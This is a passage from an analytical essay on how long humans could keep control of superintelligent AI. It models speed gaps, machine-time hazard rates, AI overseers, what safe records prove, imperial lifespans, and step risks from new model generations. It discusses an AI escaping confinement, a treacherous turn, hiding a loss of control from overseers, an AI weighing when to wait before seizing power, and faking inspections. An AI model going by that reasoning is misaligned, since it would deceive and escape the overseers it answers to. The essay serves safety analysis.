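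In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge responded to Eric Drexler's argument that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes, with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out within a few years of the prisoner's own time. At that speed, ten years of thinking take about five minutes outside.

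Vinge called a mind whose only advantage is speed "weakly superhuman". He doubted that speed could replace deeper ability, since a dog that thought for a thousand years might never reach a human insight. The thought experiment also leaves out how the prisoner escapes. If the door opens only from the outside, the prisoner has to persuade or trick someone who still reads and acts at human speed.

People can also lose control of a fast machine that isn't trying to escape. The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people may lose control simply because they act too slowly. In one of his examples, a driver with good brakes still hits a wall because they see it too late. In another, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum output and is bankrupted by unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six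 months earlier.

Anthony Aguirre applies this to superintelligence in *Control Inversion* (2025). He compares humanity to a chief executive for whom time passes 50 times more slowly than for the company. An hour-long meeting would take more than a full working week of company time, and a week's holiday almost a year. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, retells the story in *Import AI 435* (2025). The staff mean well, but the executive is too slow and too often absent for them to keep waiting, so they find ways to work around him and the company increasingly runs itself.

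Aguirre described the same problem from the employee's side on the podcast Clearer Thinking. An employee who runs 1,000 times faster than their boss and is told to invent a fusion reactor might want to ask whether it should produce 10 gigawatts or 100. If the boss takes five minutes to answer, the employee experiences a wait of three and a half days, and will probably just decide. Aguirre also imagines a more extreme version, in which a loyal AI's creator is a potted fern and the AI can ask the fern one question a week.

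*Control Inversion* lists five requirements for meaningful control: people must be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Speed doesn't affect all of these equally. To override a decision, someone has to react before it takes effect, but a limit built in beforehand works however slowly people think. Engineers can also make the system wait for approval, and Aguirre points out that a system that has to keep coming back for feedback runs at human speed. The speed gap therefore matters only as far as people let the system act without waiting. They have a strong incentive to do so, because waiting wastes most of the system's speed.

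The executive's loss of control is temporary if he can still halt the company, learn what it has been doing and reverse it. The loss becomes permanent when he can no longer do so, for example because stopping the company for as long as he needs to catch up would ruin its customers.

### Converting between clocks

Machine time measures how much thinking an AI does. A machine-year is the amount that a system running at human speed would do in a year. Suppose the chance of permanently losing control is 0.1% per machine-year. A system that runs 50 times faster gets through 50 machine-years in each calendar year, so the risk per calendar year is

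1 − (1 − 0.001)^50 ≈ 4.9%

The control half-life is still 693 machine-years, but these now pass in about 14 calendar years.

| Speed compared with humans | Risk per calendar year | Control half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.1% | 693 years |
| 10 times | 1% | 69 years |
| 50 times | 4.9% | 14 years |
| 1,000 times | 63% | 8 months |
| 1 million times | practically 100% | 6 hours |

Nobody knows which row would apply to a superintelligence. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) repeats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of neurons, which fire at most a few hundred times a second, with computer chips, which run at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. A computer may need an enormous number of cycles for a single thought, so this ratio doesn't measure relative thinking speed. Aguirre suggests in *Keep the Future Human* that superintelligent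 systems could run hundreds of times faster than people.

If risk accumulates only in machine time, running faster adds no risk to a given amount of work. A thousand machine-years of research carry a 63% risk whether they take a thousand calendar years or twenty. People could also run the system less. At 50 times human speed, it would complete a machine-year in just over a week, and they could then switch it off until the following year. Speed is therefore of little concern to someone who wants only enough AI research to prepare a safe handover, but it matters much more to someone who wants a superintelligence to run continuously for centuries.

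### Which risks follow which clock

Different causes of losing control follow different clocks:

| Clock | Possible causes of permanent loss | Effect of an AI that thinks 50 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | Wars, coups, a new generation that cares less about control, ageing hardware | None directly |
| Machine time | The AI's search for a way past its safeguards, drift in its goals as it learns | Up to 50 times the yearly risk |
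| Number of decisions | Situations that the safeguards don't cover | Up to 50 times the yearly risk |
| Number of major changes | A flawed new model, a flawed rewrite of the code | Depends on whether changes come faster |

Risk from political causes may build up mostly in human time. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the long-term future, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that civilisations seem to have a half-life, since their risk of collapse doesn't appear to rise with age. If human institutions keep failing at their usual rate, a faster AI doesn't change this part of the risk.

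The number of new situations a system faces is a better measure of accumulated risk than the number of decisions it makes, because most decisions repeat situations it has already handled safely. Counting decisions can give absurd results. Yampolskiy's example of a billion decisions a second for a century comes to about 3 × 10^18. If each decision carried its own separate risk, that risk would have to stay below about 1 in 300 billion billion to keep the total under 1%.

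The number of decisions also depends on how many copies are running. Fifty copies at human speed can make as many decisions as one copy at 50 times that speed. With the fifty slower copies, overseers would have just as much to review but more time to react to each decision.

The risk from major changes accumulates with each change, rather than with human or machine time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calls the risk from each gain in ability step hazard, and the risk from keeping a model in use state hazard. Slower development adds months of state hazard but leaves the step hazard unchanged. Gan counts state hazard in calendar months, so the monthly figure might need to be higher for a model that ran faster.

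Several clocks can run at once. Let a be the yearly hazard from causes that follow the calendar, b the hazard per machine-year from causes that follow machine time, and s the AI's speed compared with humans. As long as the risks are small:

yearly hazard ≈ a + s × b

A total risk of 0.1% a year at human speed gives a half-life of 693 years. If half of that risk follows machine time, running the AI 50 times faster raises the yearly risk to about 2.6% and cuts the half-life to 27 years. If only a hundredth of it follows machine time, the half-life is still about 465 years. A small share that follows machine time can therefore shorten the half-life considerably, though far less than if all the risk did.

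### Delays that thinking can't shorten

How much of the risk accumulates in machine time depends partly on how much an AI can achieve just by thinking. Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that an AI that needed new physical technology to take control would have to run experiments, and that intelligence doesn't make experiments finish sooner.

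Luuk simulated agents that make progress by testing hypotheses. More intelligent agents choose better hypotheses, but each test takes the same time for every agent. Even an agent that always chose the best available test took 902 units of time when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when tests were about a hundred times faster.

Faster thinking shortens only the part of a takeover that isn't spent waiting. Suppose a human-speed AI would need a year to take control, half of it spent waiting for experiments, deliveries or human signatures. An AI that thinks 50 times faster would still need just over six months. If waiting took up only a tenth of the year, the faster AI would need about six weeks, and with no waiting it would need about a week.

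People can add delays on purpose. Luuk made some steps in the simulation require slow authorisation. This cut a highly intelligent agent's advantage over one that chose almost at random from 77-fold to 18-fold where tests were fast, and from 82-fold to 43-fold where tests were slow. The delays affected the intelligent agent more because it wasted little time on anything else.

Luuk makes an exception for purely digital settings, such as automated money transfers or changes to cloud systems, where an AI could act before anyone responded. He recommends putting "physics in the loop" there, for example by requiring several people to approve an action or turn physical keys. He presents the simulation as an illustration of his argument rather than a model of real AI systems.

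The slow executive is a good test of this advice, because his staff learn to bypass approval steps. Luuk also expects commercial pressure to wear these steps down, and the fastest rival would have the fewest of them. Approval steps would slow an AI that wanted to seize power quickly, but they might not survive decades in which every delay cost money and no disaster had happened.

### When correction speeds up too

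If correction speeds up as much as the danger does, the total risk over all time doesn't change. Suppose the risk of permanently losing control follows Ord's series, in which the risk starts at 1% per century and each century's risk is nine-tenths of the previous century's. The chance of never losing control is then 90.46%. If everything happens 50 times faster, people face a century's risk in two years. They go through the same sequence of risks sooner, so the chance is still 90.46%.

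The difference would matter to people alive today, however. At the original pace, they would face a risk of about 0.2% over the next 20 years. At 50 times the pace, they would go through the first ten centuries of the series in those 20 years and face a risk of about 6%. If they got through that period, they would then be much safer than they could have been at the slower pace.

Now suppose that the danger runs 50 times faster but people still need a full century to cut the risk by a tenth. Every factor in the product has to be raised to the fiftieth power. The chance of getting through the first century falls from 99% to 0.99^50, or about 61%, and the chance of never losing control falls to

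0.9046^50 ≈ 0.7%

In between, what matters is the ratio of the two speeds:

| Speed of the danger | Speed of correction | Chance of never losing control |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 100 times | 95% |
| 50 times | 50 times | 90% |
| 50 times | 25 times | 82% |
| 50 times | 10 times | 61% |
| 50 times | Human speed | 0.7% |

The gap between the AI's speed and the speed of correction can make the loss of control certain only if it keeps growing, because a fixed gap multiplies a finite sum by a constant, such as 50, and the result is still finite. In Ord's series the risk halves about every 660 years, so if the AI's speed doubled every 660 years while correction stayed at human speed, the two effects would cancel and the yearly risk would never fall. Physical limits on computing would presumably stop the doubling eventually.

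Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a similar choice for technology as a whole. They consider a hazard rate that scales with the speed of technological progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). If progress is s times faster, each stage of technology is s^ζ times as dangerous per year but lasts only 1/s as long. With policy held fixed, the total risk is therefore multiplied by s^(ζ − 1).

When ζ is 0, the risk at each stage depends on how much calendar time the stage takes, so making progress 50 times as fast cuts the total risk to a fiftieth. When ζ is 1, each new technology carries a fixed risk however quickly it arrives, so the total doesn't change. When ζ is 2, the same speedup makes the total 50 times as large. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that a value above 1 means that experiments are riskier when run at the same time than when run one after another. That would be true if people needed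 the results of one experiment to make the next one safe.

Nobody has measured whether safety work would keep pace, and in Gan's main scenario it doesn't fully do so. By the end of the period he models, better AI makes research into new capabilities ten times as fast for the same computing power but makes safety research no more productive. Gan also considers a policy under which a lab first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops its models at the original pace, up to a year late. Even when he assumes that safety research is only just productive enough for the policy to meet its limits on risk and delay, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. He cites Dario Amodei's view that today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago, but says this doesn't give regulators a number to rely on.

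### Using fast AI to watch fast AI

The obvious way to speed up correction is to have other AI systems do it. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* lists among its main counterarguments that AI will probably speed up the detection of risks and the response to them, as well as the risks themselves.

AI Impacts also questions how much civilisation's survival has ever depended on deliberate steering. If it has depended on steering very little, people might survive events that move too fast for them to steer. But this reply doesn't show that humans can keep control, because they don't control an unsteered future even if it goes well.

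Overseers don't have to be perfect. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Sandberg said that once processes are reliable enough, people can combine them into one with a much lower error rate, and he thinks this might happen with AI. The simplest case is a majority vote among three independent checkers. If each is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. But if each is wrong 60% of the time, the majority's error rate rises to about 65%. Checkers built on similar models would also share many mistakes, which would reduce the benefit of voting.

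The fast overseers also run on machine time. If the executive's deputy has a 0.1% chance of turning against him in each machine-year, then at 50 times human speed the chance is again 4.9% per calendar year. The deputy lowers the overall risk only if he is more trustworthy than the company he watches, or if the executive can still recover after the deputy fails.

A chain of overseers, each twice as fast as the one above, would avoid any large gap in speed. Six such steps cover a 64-fold difference. But suppose that each step has a 0.1% chance of failing per year of the slower party's time, and that one failure is enough to lose control. The risks per calendar year are then 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 3.2%, which combine to about 6.1%. If people watched the fastest system directly, at a risk of 0.1% per year of its own time, the risk per calendar year would be 6.2%. The chain is therefore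 worthwhile only if a smaller gap makes each step much safer, which is plausible but unproven.

Fast overseers can react in time, but people then have to judge at human speed whether the overseers are trustworthy. Aguirre regards leaving AI systems to manage new technologies as a very problematic delegation of control. People would have more time to judge if they started early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building and testing AI tools for decision-making before progress becomes very fast, so that they are already in wide use by then. People could compare these tools with their own judgement while they could still follow the work. They could also keep some tools simple and rely most on those, since they would be the easiest to inspect.

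## What a long safe record shows about future risk

Whichever measure of time the risk follows, nobody would know the hazard rate when people first switched on a superintelligence. They would have to estimate it partly from experience, and a century without a permanent loss of control would look reassuring. How much it should reassure them depends on whether the danger arises afresh each year or comes from a fixed fact about the system that nobody knows yet.

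### A recurring danger or an unknown fact

*The role of epistemic vs. aleatory uncertainty in quantifying AI-Xrisk*, a LessWrong post, takes back its writer's earlier calculation. The writer had concluded that if running an AI system called SketchyBot for one month has a 5% chance of destroying the world, running it for five years, or 60 months, would destroy the world with probability 1 − 0.95^60, which is about 95%.

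The post separates two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is chance, like the next toss of a fair coin. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about how things are, such as whether the coin is fair. The 95% figure is right only if all of the 5% is chance that recurs every month. Suppose instead that there is a 5% probability that SketchyBot destroys the world on its first day, and that it is otherwise completely safe. The first month is as risky as before, but the other 59 add no risk, so the total stays at 5%.

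The same goes for copies. If sixty copies run for a month and each has its own separate 5% chance of causing disaster, the total risk is 95%, but it is only 5% if the copies are either all safe or all deadly. Making the copies think faster doesn't raise that 5% either, though people would find out sooner whether they are safe.

Readers of the post pointed out that the difference between chance and ignorance doesn't quite match the difference between risks that accumulate and risks that don't. One imagined an AI whose values come out good or bad at random when someone first turns it on, and then never change. That risk is pure chance, but it doesn't accumulate. Another, who maintained computer systems for a living, said that most failures come just after people install new hardware or code, so nearly all of the 5% might fall at the beginning.

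A third reader said that the calculation requires the months to be independent, meaning that the chance of failure in one must not depend on what happened in the others. This reader also gave an example in which the risk from ignorance does accumulate. In it, an AI has good values but goes badly wrong on 1% of all possible questions, and nobody knows which. The flaw is fixed, but each unrelated question carries a new 1% risk, so the chance of at least one failure over 100 questions is about 63%. A fixed flaw can therefore create a recurring risk if the system keeps meeting new situations.

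This is consistent with the survival formula. For the SketchyBot that is either safe or deadly, the monthly survival factors are 95%, 100%, 100% and so on. The mistake was to apply the first month's 5% risk to later months.

The third reader considered dangers that might build up the whole time a system is running, and recommended estimating the chance that the system ever becomes dangerous, because people have much better intuitions about that than about the risk per second. The reply was that rates are still useful, because some systems might become dangerous only after an extremely long time, people might want to run a risky system briefly, and a distant danger leaves time to prepare. For permanent control, this advice is hard to follow, because the running time has no end and nobody has reliable intuitions about forever. Over shorter periods, it can be used to check estimated rates. Someone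 who believes in a 5% monthly risk but puts the five-year risk at 20% must think the monthly risk falls steeply.

Uncertainty about which model is right can also raise the total risk. If someone is 90% confident that the danger is settled on the first day and 10% confident that it recurs every month, the five-year risk is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 14%. The post still puts a lot of weight on a roughly constant risk for each second a system is on, for example because it might break out of confinement or reach a critical insight.

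### Why the average risk falls when no system gets safer

Suppose a superintelligence has either a 1% chance each year of permanently escaping control or no chance at all, and people consider these equally likely. They can't tell which is true, so they watch to see whether it escapes.

The chance of keeping control forever is 50%, because the safe kind never fails and the dangerous kind eventually does. A dangerous system has a 0.99^100, or 36.6%, chance of getting through a century. After 100 safe years, the confidence that the system is the safe kind is therefore

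0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.366) ≈ 73%

| Safe years so far | Confidence in the safe kind | Risk in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 73% | 0.27% |
| 300 | 95% | 0.05% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 0.007% |

The risk in the last column is an average over the two kinds of system. It falls even though neither kind changes, because worlds with a dangerous system drop out of the average when humans lose control. If there were 1,000 worlds, half with a safe system and half with a dangerous one, humans would still have control after a century in all 500 of the safe worlds and about 183 of the dangerous ones. In the following year, they would lose it in about two of these 683 worlds, a risk of 0.27%.

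These falling averages add up to a finite sum, as yearly risks must if control is to have any chance of lasting forever. In Ord's series, the risk falls because each century's work makes later centuries safer. Here the average falls even though nobody has done anything to reduce the risk, so people who credited their safety programme for the fall would be mistaken.

Compounding the average yearly risk would also be misleading. At 0.5% a year, the chance of keeping control for 1,000 years would be 0.7%, but in this example it is just over 50%. In general, if the yearly risk is fixed but unknown, compounding its average never overstates the chance of keeping control and usually understates it.

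The hopeful result depends on the possibility that the yearly risk is exactly zero. If the better kind of system has a yearly risk of 0.01% instead, 100 safe years still raise confidence in it to 73%, but the chance of keeping control forever is zero. A safe century is good evidence against a yearly risk of 1% but almost useless for distinguishing 0.01% from zero. Someone who initially thought those two equally likely would be only 50.2% confident in zero after 100 safe years, and would need about 10,000 to reach 73%. Experience could therefore rule out a high minimum yearly risk within a few centuries, but no record of a realistic length could show that the minimum is zero.

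The confidence justified by a safe century also depends on the starting odds. A safe century multiplies the odds in favour of the safe kind by about 2.7, so 10% confidence rises to 23%, while 1% confidence rises to only 2.7%. Nobody has a good basis for choosing a starting point. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that little empirical evidence exists about AI catastrophes and that experts often fall back on their best guesses.

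### The rule of succession

The example allowed only two yearly risks. In the eighteenth century the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to expect if every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely at the start. If the yearly risk is p, the chance of n safe years is (1 − p)^n. Averaged over all values of p, this comes to 1/(n + 1). The average chance of n + m safe years is likewise 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of m more safe years after n have passed:

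(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 100 safe years, the chance of another 100 is 101/201, or about 50%. The chance of another 1,000 is about 9%, and of another 10,000 about 1%. As a rule of thumb, if control has lasted a given number of years, it has about an even chance of lasting that many more.

On this reading of the record, the risk in the next year falls from 1/102 after 100 safe years to 1/1,002 after 1,000. This is the middle path from the discussion of existential security, on which the risk falls so slowly that the probability of permanent control is zero, however long the safe record grows.

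That conclusion is fragile, because spreading the probability evenly over all failure rates gives none of it to a rate of exactly zero. Suppose someone reserves a 1% probability for a system that can never fail and spreads the other 99% evenly. Under the even spread, 100 safe years had only a 1 in 101 chance of happening, so observing them multiplies the odds that the system can never fail by 101. Confidence that control will last forever rises from 1% to 50.5%. After the same 100 safe years, permanent control looks either impossible or slightly more likely than not, depending on a small difference in what people assumed beforehand.

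The rule also gives a far more pessimistic estimate for the first year than most people would. It assumes the yearly risk is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, which averages 50%, so it implies an even chance of losing control in that year. The rule's results also depend on the unit of time. If a safe century counts as one period rather than 100, the estimated chance of another safe century rises from 50% to 67%.

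The rule also assumes that future years will resemble past ones. Suppose the risk depends on machine time, where one machine-year is a year of running at human speed, and the system has run safely at that speed for 100 years. If people then run it 50 times faster, the next century will contain 5,000 machine-years, and under the rule the chance of getting through them safely is 101/5,101, or about 2%.

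### How long human rule has lasted

Historians have no record of anyone controlling a superintelligence, but they have many of people controlling other people. If states became steadily safer as they aged, that would be some reason to expect the same of institutions that control AI.

On the whole, empires don't seem to become safer as they age. In 2011 Samuel Arbesman studied 41 empires that existed between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. They lasted 220 years on average, and their lifespans roughly followed an exponential distribution, as Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* explains. A constant risk of collapse, in this case about 0.45% a year, produces this pattern, and under a constant risk an empire's age doesn't help predict how soon it will fall. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) repeated the analysis with 168 empires from the past five thousand years.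 Their average lifespan was 298 years, which corresponds to a risk of about 0.34% a year, and a statistical test found no significant departure from the exponential pattern. The test was lenient because the exponential curve's average was taken from the same data.

Haywood's *Here today, gone tomorrow?* reports that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE also ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of 10 years. *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* finds that farming civilisations faced a constant risk of ending.

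Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023) disagree. They applied survival analysis, a method more often used to study death and mechanical failure, to 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800. The risk of ending rose steeply over a state's first two centuries and then levelled off. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) adds that a second database, of 291 societies, gave a similar result. According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), the pattern held in Europe, China and the Americas. Even so, the risk rises less for states than for people, whose risk of death keeps doubling every six or seven years.

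Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as an ending. In the larger of Scheffer's two databases, which Kemp (2024) built and describes in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, an ending can be a complete collapse, a change in the form of government, as when Rome went from republic to empire, or merely a new ruling family in China. Ciliberti also counts every Chinese dynasty separately, but treats the Roman Empire and the Byzantine Empire as single entities that each lasted just over a thousand years. His five longest-lived cases include Elam, in what is now Iran, and the Republic of Venice. Kemp leaves out both Elam and the Venetian Empire because their dates or their status as states were too uncertain. Choices like these have the most effect on the oldest states, where there are few cases.

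A constant rate of collapse across many empires may also hide ageing in individual ones. Empires surely differed in strength, and the weak ones would have tended to fall first. As with the safe and dangerous systems above, this would make the average risk fall with age even if no empire changed. If the average stayed level, something probably offset that decline, and the likeliest explanation is that individual empires became more fragile with age.

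If safeguards age, a long safe record can be a sign that failure is closer. Suppose some safeguards are certain to break at one of the first ten shocks, and each of the ten is equally likely to be the one that breaks them. The chance that the next shock breaks them is 10% at the start, 20% after they have withstood five, and 100% after nine.

People might be able to detect this kind of decline. Resilience describes four crises among the Pueblo farming societies of what is now the American south-west, in about AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285. Each recovery was slower than the one before. Systems often recover more slowly from disturbances as they approach a breaking point. The overseers of an AI could therefore track how long they take to repair each lapse, as well as whether they have lost control. A century of slower and slower repairs would be a worse record than a century with equally frequent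 lapses but faster and faster repairs.

Evidence of falling risk is scarcer. Kemp mentions a study of 22 Chinese dynasties whose lifespans followed a power law, which implies that a dynasty's risk of ending falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is its age. The sample is small, and such a fall is again too slow for permanent survival. The clearest case comes from Svolik's *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014), in which he looked for an age at which a democracy's risk of breakdown drops sharply and stays low. He found one for military coups but not for takeovers by incumbents, in which elected leaders make themselves dictators.

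### What states can teach about superintelligence

When a state ends, humanity seldom loses control permanently. Other people take over and humans go on governing themselves, so for humanity the fall is a lapse. Applying the empires' death rate directly to superintelligence would give only about a 3.5% chance of keeping control for 1,000 years, even at Ciliberti's lower rate. But if only one fall in ten led to permanent loss, the yearly risk would be about 0.03% and the half-life of control about 2,000 years. The one-in-ten share is invented, and we can't estimate the real share from history.

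Rulers have also never faced subjects who were far more intelligent than they were and still improving. The data on states are mainly evidence about the part of the risk that depends on the passage of time, and they provide hardly any evidence about the part that comes from the AI itself.

The record of ancient empires is therefore more useful as a warning than as a reassurance. If institutions that rule over humans don't reliably become safer with age, institutions that control superintelligence would need a special reason to. They might have one in the error correction that Finnveden and colleagues describe, which no ancient empire could use.

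Svolik's result is also suggestive because an AI that people gradually trusted with more decisions would be more like an incumbent than a coup plotter. Coup plotters are armed people outside the government, while an incumbent already holds power that others have lawfully given them. Democracies seem to get better at preventing coups, but even old ones may remain vulnerable to takeover by an incumbent. The comparison is limited, since incumbents can die or lose elections and a superintelligence might do neither.

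### An AI that waits

Unlike an empire, an AI might choose to behave well until it could be confident of taking control. AI researchers call this a treacherous turn. The LessWrong post gives it as the reason the absence of visible danger isn't strong evidence that an advanced AI is safe, though the post still considers that absence "a nontrivial amount of evidence".

In the earlier example, a safe century counted as evidence because a dangerous system would probably have failed by then. If the dangerous system is waiting, a safe century is just what people would see in either case. Suppose there is again a 50% chance that the system is safe, but that the dangerous half divides equally into an impatient kind, with a 1% chance of escape each year, and a kind that makes no attempt for the first 100 years:

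| Kind of system | At the start | After 100 safe years |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 59% |
| Dangerous and impatient | 25% | 11% |
| Dangerous and waiting | 25% | 30% |

The safe record makes the waiting kind more likely, because it is evidence against only the impatient kind. However long the record grows, the safe kind is never more than twice as likely as the waiting kind, so the probability of the safe kind cannot rise above 67%.

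The yearly risk would also appear to fall, from 0.25% in the first year to 0.11% in the hundredth. If the waiting kind got its opportunity in year 101, and was sure to succeed, the risk that year would be 30%. Nobody could predict this jump from the earlier figures. The opportunity might come when the long safe record persuaded people to hand over a vital task, such as running their defences.

Unnoticed losses similarly make a safe record weaker evidence. In the original example, suppose that half of all permanent losses go unnoticed for at least a century because the AI makes it look as if people are still in control. After 100 apparently safe years, confidence in the safe kind is again 59%, and there is about a 19% chance that humans have already lost control without knowing it.

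Waiting can be costly for the AI, though, and this limits the objection. People might discover its plans, retrain it or replace it before it acts. Let s be its chance of success if it acts now, s′ its chance a year from now, and d the chance that people stop it during the year. If it cares only about eventual success, it gains by waiting when

(1 − d) × s′ > s

This has the same form as the rule for when people should postpone a handover. If the AI's chance of success would rise from 50% to 60% in a year, waiting is better when d is 10%, because 0.9 × 60% is 54%. When d is 20%, waiting gives it a 48% chance, so acting at once is better. People could therefore make long waits less attractive, and a safe record more informative, by inspecting and replacing systems often. This might also provoke an early attempt, which would help only if people could defeat it. And an AI that expected to become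 much stronger, or that would accept a successor with the same goals acting in its place, could still do better by waiting.

### Evidence about the system's motives

One reply is that people don't have to rely on the record alone. Laplace made much the same point about his own rule, which counts past successes and is for cases where people know nothing else. He used it to calculate the odds that the sun would rise the next day, given that it had always risen, and then remarked that the odds were far higher for anyone who understood what makes it rise.

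For an AI, the equivalent would be evidence about its goals other than its good behaviour. Researchers might examine its internal workings for signs of a hidden plan, or study how training shaped its goals. As an invented example, suppose an inspection clears 95% of safe systems and only 10% of dangerous ones, whether impatient or waiting. If the system passes after 100 safe years, confidence that it is safe rises from 59% to 93%.

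Nearly all of the increase comes from the inspection. A system that passed it with no safety record would already deserve 90% confidence. The century of safe operation then adds about three percentage points by making the impatient kind less likely. So the record becomes useful again, but only as a supplement to the evidence about motives.

How much a passed inspection raises confidence depends on how hard the inspection is to fool. If a waiting AI could pass it nine times in ten, a pass after 100 safe years would raise confidence only to 67%. Passing two independent inspections with the original accuracy would raise it above 99%, but a second inspection with the same blind spot as the first would add nothing.

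Evidence that depends on the AI's choices is the easiest for it to fake. People could give the AI what looks like a real chance to seize power and see what it does. A year in which it passes up such a chance is much better evidence of safety than a year in which it never had one, provided that it believed the chance was real. But a superintelligence might well recognise the trap, or wait for a better opportunity. Evidence from its internal workings doesn't depend on what it decides to do in a test, but researchers would have to understand those workings well enough to recognise a motive, and a system that knew their methods might learn to hide it.

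Even a correct judgment of an AI's motives applies only to the goals it had when researchers examined it. If those goals can change as it learns, each year brings a new chance that a safe system has become dangerous, and inspectors would have to keep checking for as long as humans wanted to stay in control.

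## Whether each new generation of AI brings the risk back

Even if inspectors were certain of one system's goals, they would have to inspect its replacement from scratch. Each replacement carries its own risk, which may not fall just because people have learned to run the current system safely. If every new generation of AI brought back the danger overcome in the last, the yearly risk would never settle near zero.

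### Risk per year and risk per change

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk lasts as long as the situation that causes it. For example, the longer people go without a way to deflect asteroids, the more likely a large one is to hit the Earth. A step risk comes from moving to a new situation, so people face it once for each move. Gan divides the risk from AI in the same way, into a state hazard and a step hazard.

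Running an unchanged superintelligence poses a state risk, and each replacement or major rewrite poses a step risk. Let h be the yearly risk of running the system, c the risk at each change, and m the number of changes per year. As long as the risks are small:

yearly hazard ≈ h + m × c

Suppose each replacement of the AI with a new generation carries a 0.1% risk of losing control, and all other causes together carry a risk of 0.01% a year. With one replacement every ten years, the total risk is 0.02% a year, and the chance of still having control falls to 50% after about 3,500 years. With one replacement a month, the total risk is about 1.2% a year, the chance falls to 50% after about 57 years, and replacements account for 99% of the risk.

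A step can create a new state risk. The invention of nuclear weapons was a step, and the danger from the arsenals has continued ever since. A step can also reduce a state risk, which gives people a safety reason to take it. If a replacement carries a 1% risk but cuts the running risk from 0.1% to 0.05% a year, the reduction offsets the added risk after 20 years. A second replacement that also carried a 1% risk and halved the running risk again would take 40 years, and a third would take 80. Someone who cared only about keeping control for a fixed period would therefore stop replacing the system at some point. Developers usually have other reasons to continue, such as greater capability and pressure from rivals.

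The total risk from changes stays bounded if the changes stop. Fifty replacements at 0.1% each carry a combined risk of about 4.9%, and after that only the running risk remains. The total also stays bounded if each change is sufficiently safer than the last, because the finite-sum condition applies to generations as well as years. If the first change carries a 0.1% risk and each later one carries 95% of the risk of the one before, the risks add up to no more than 2%, however many changes there are and however quickly they come. But if the risk of the nth change is 0.1% divided by n, the sum of the risks grows without limit as the changes continue.

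Taking smaller steps may lower the total risk, depending on how the risk of each step varies with its size. Suppose that one big leap in ability carries a 1% risk and that people could make it in ten equal steps instead. If risk is proportional to the size of the step, the total stays at about 1%. If it is proportional to the square of the size, the total falls to about 0.1%. If each step carries the same 1% risk as the big leap, the total rises to almost 10%. Engels and colleagues found that oversight generally became harder as the gap in ability widened, but that doesn't show whether ten small steps are safer than one big one.

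### The bathtub curve

Engineers often plot a product's hazard rate against its age. For many products the curve falls at first, stays level for a long time and then rises, like the outline of a bathtub. Early failures come from faults in design or manufacture, failures in the level period come mostly from chance events, and late failures come from wear.

As an invented example, suppose a new system carries a 1% risk of permanent loss of control in its first year, 0.5% in its second, and 0.1% in each year from the third to the twentieth. After that, the risk grows by 0.1 percentage points every year. If each replacement starts the same curve again, the risk depends on how often people replace the system:

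| Time between replacements | Average yearly risk | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% | 63% |
| 5 years | 0.36% | 30% |
| 20 years | 0.17% | 15% |
| 50 years | 1.1% | 66% |

Yearly replacement keeps people in the dangerous first year for good, while replacement every 50 years exposes them to three decades of wear.

Manufacturers deal with early faults through burn-in, running parts under supervision before putting them into service so that the weak ones fail harmlessly. Testing an AI system before release serves the same purpose. If it removed nine-tenths of the first-year risk in the example and four-fifths of the second-year risk, the early peak would disappear, and frequent replacement would not increase the risk. But burn-in works only if failures during the test are harmless, and a superintelligence might already be able to escape during testing.

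The curve for a manufactured part also describes a large population. The failure rate falls early on partly because weak parts break and leave the population, even if no individual part improves. This cannot happen with a single superintelligence. People also could not easily tell where on the curve they were, because engineers locate a product on its curve by watching many copies fail.

Software doesn't wear out, but an old system that nobody modifies could still become more dangerous because its surroundings change. People put it to new uses, attackers study it, and the engineers who understood it retire. People could patch it instead of replacing it, but each patch is a small change with a small step risk.

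### Whether the changes would ever end

Ord suggests that technology may have a ceiling, in which case the largest changes will eventually stop, but there is little sign of one yet. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, according to OpenAI's launch page. That score is close to the highest the test can measure, and OpenAI was already preparing a more capable successor.

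A ceiling on capability would not limit how often people changed the systems. People would still need to replace hardware and fix faults, and they would also give the systems new work. A system that learned continuously would always be changing, so its step risk would become part of its running risk.

Changes at the ceiling might still be much safer than earlier ones, because engineers would be replacing a system with another of about the same ability, and much of what they had learned about the old one would apply to the new one. This is the strongest argument that the risk per change will keep falling. It holds only if humans still have control when they reach the ceiling, and even then the state risk of living with such systems would remain.

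People could also set a ceiling themselves by agreeing to stop building new generations of AI. That would end the step risk for as long as the agreement held, but each year there would be a risk that somebody breaks it.

### A half-life for AI agents

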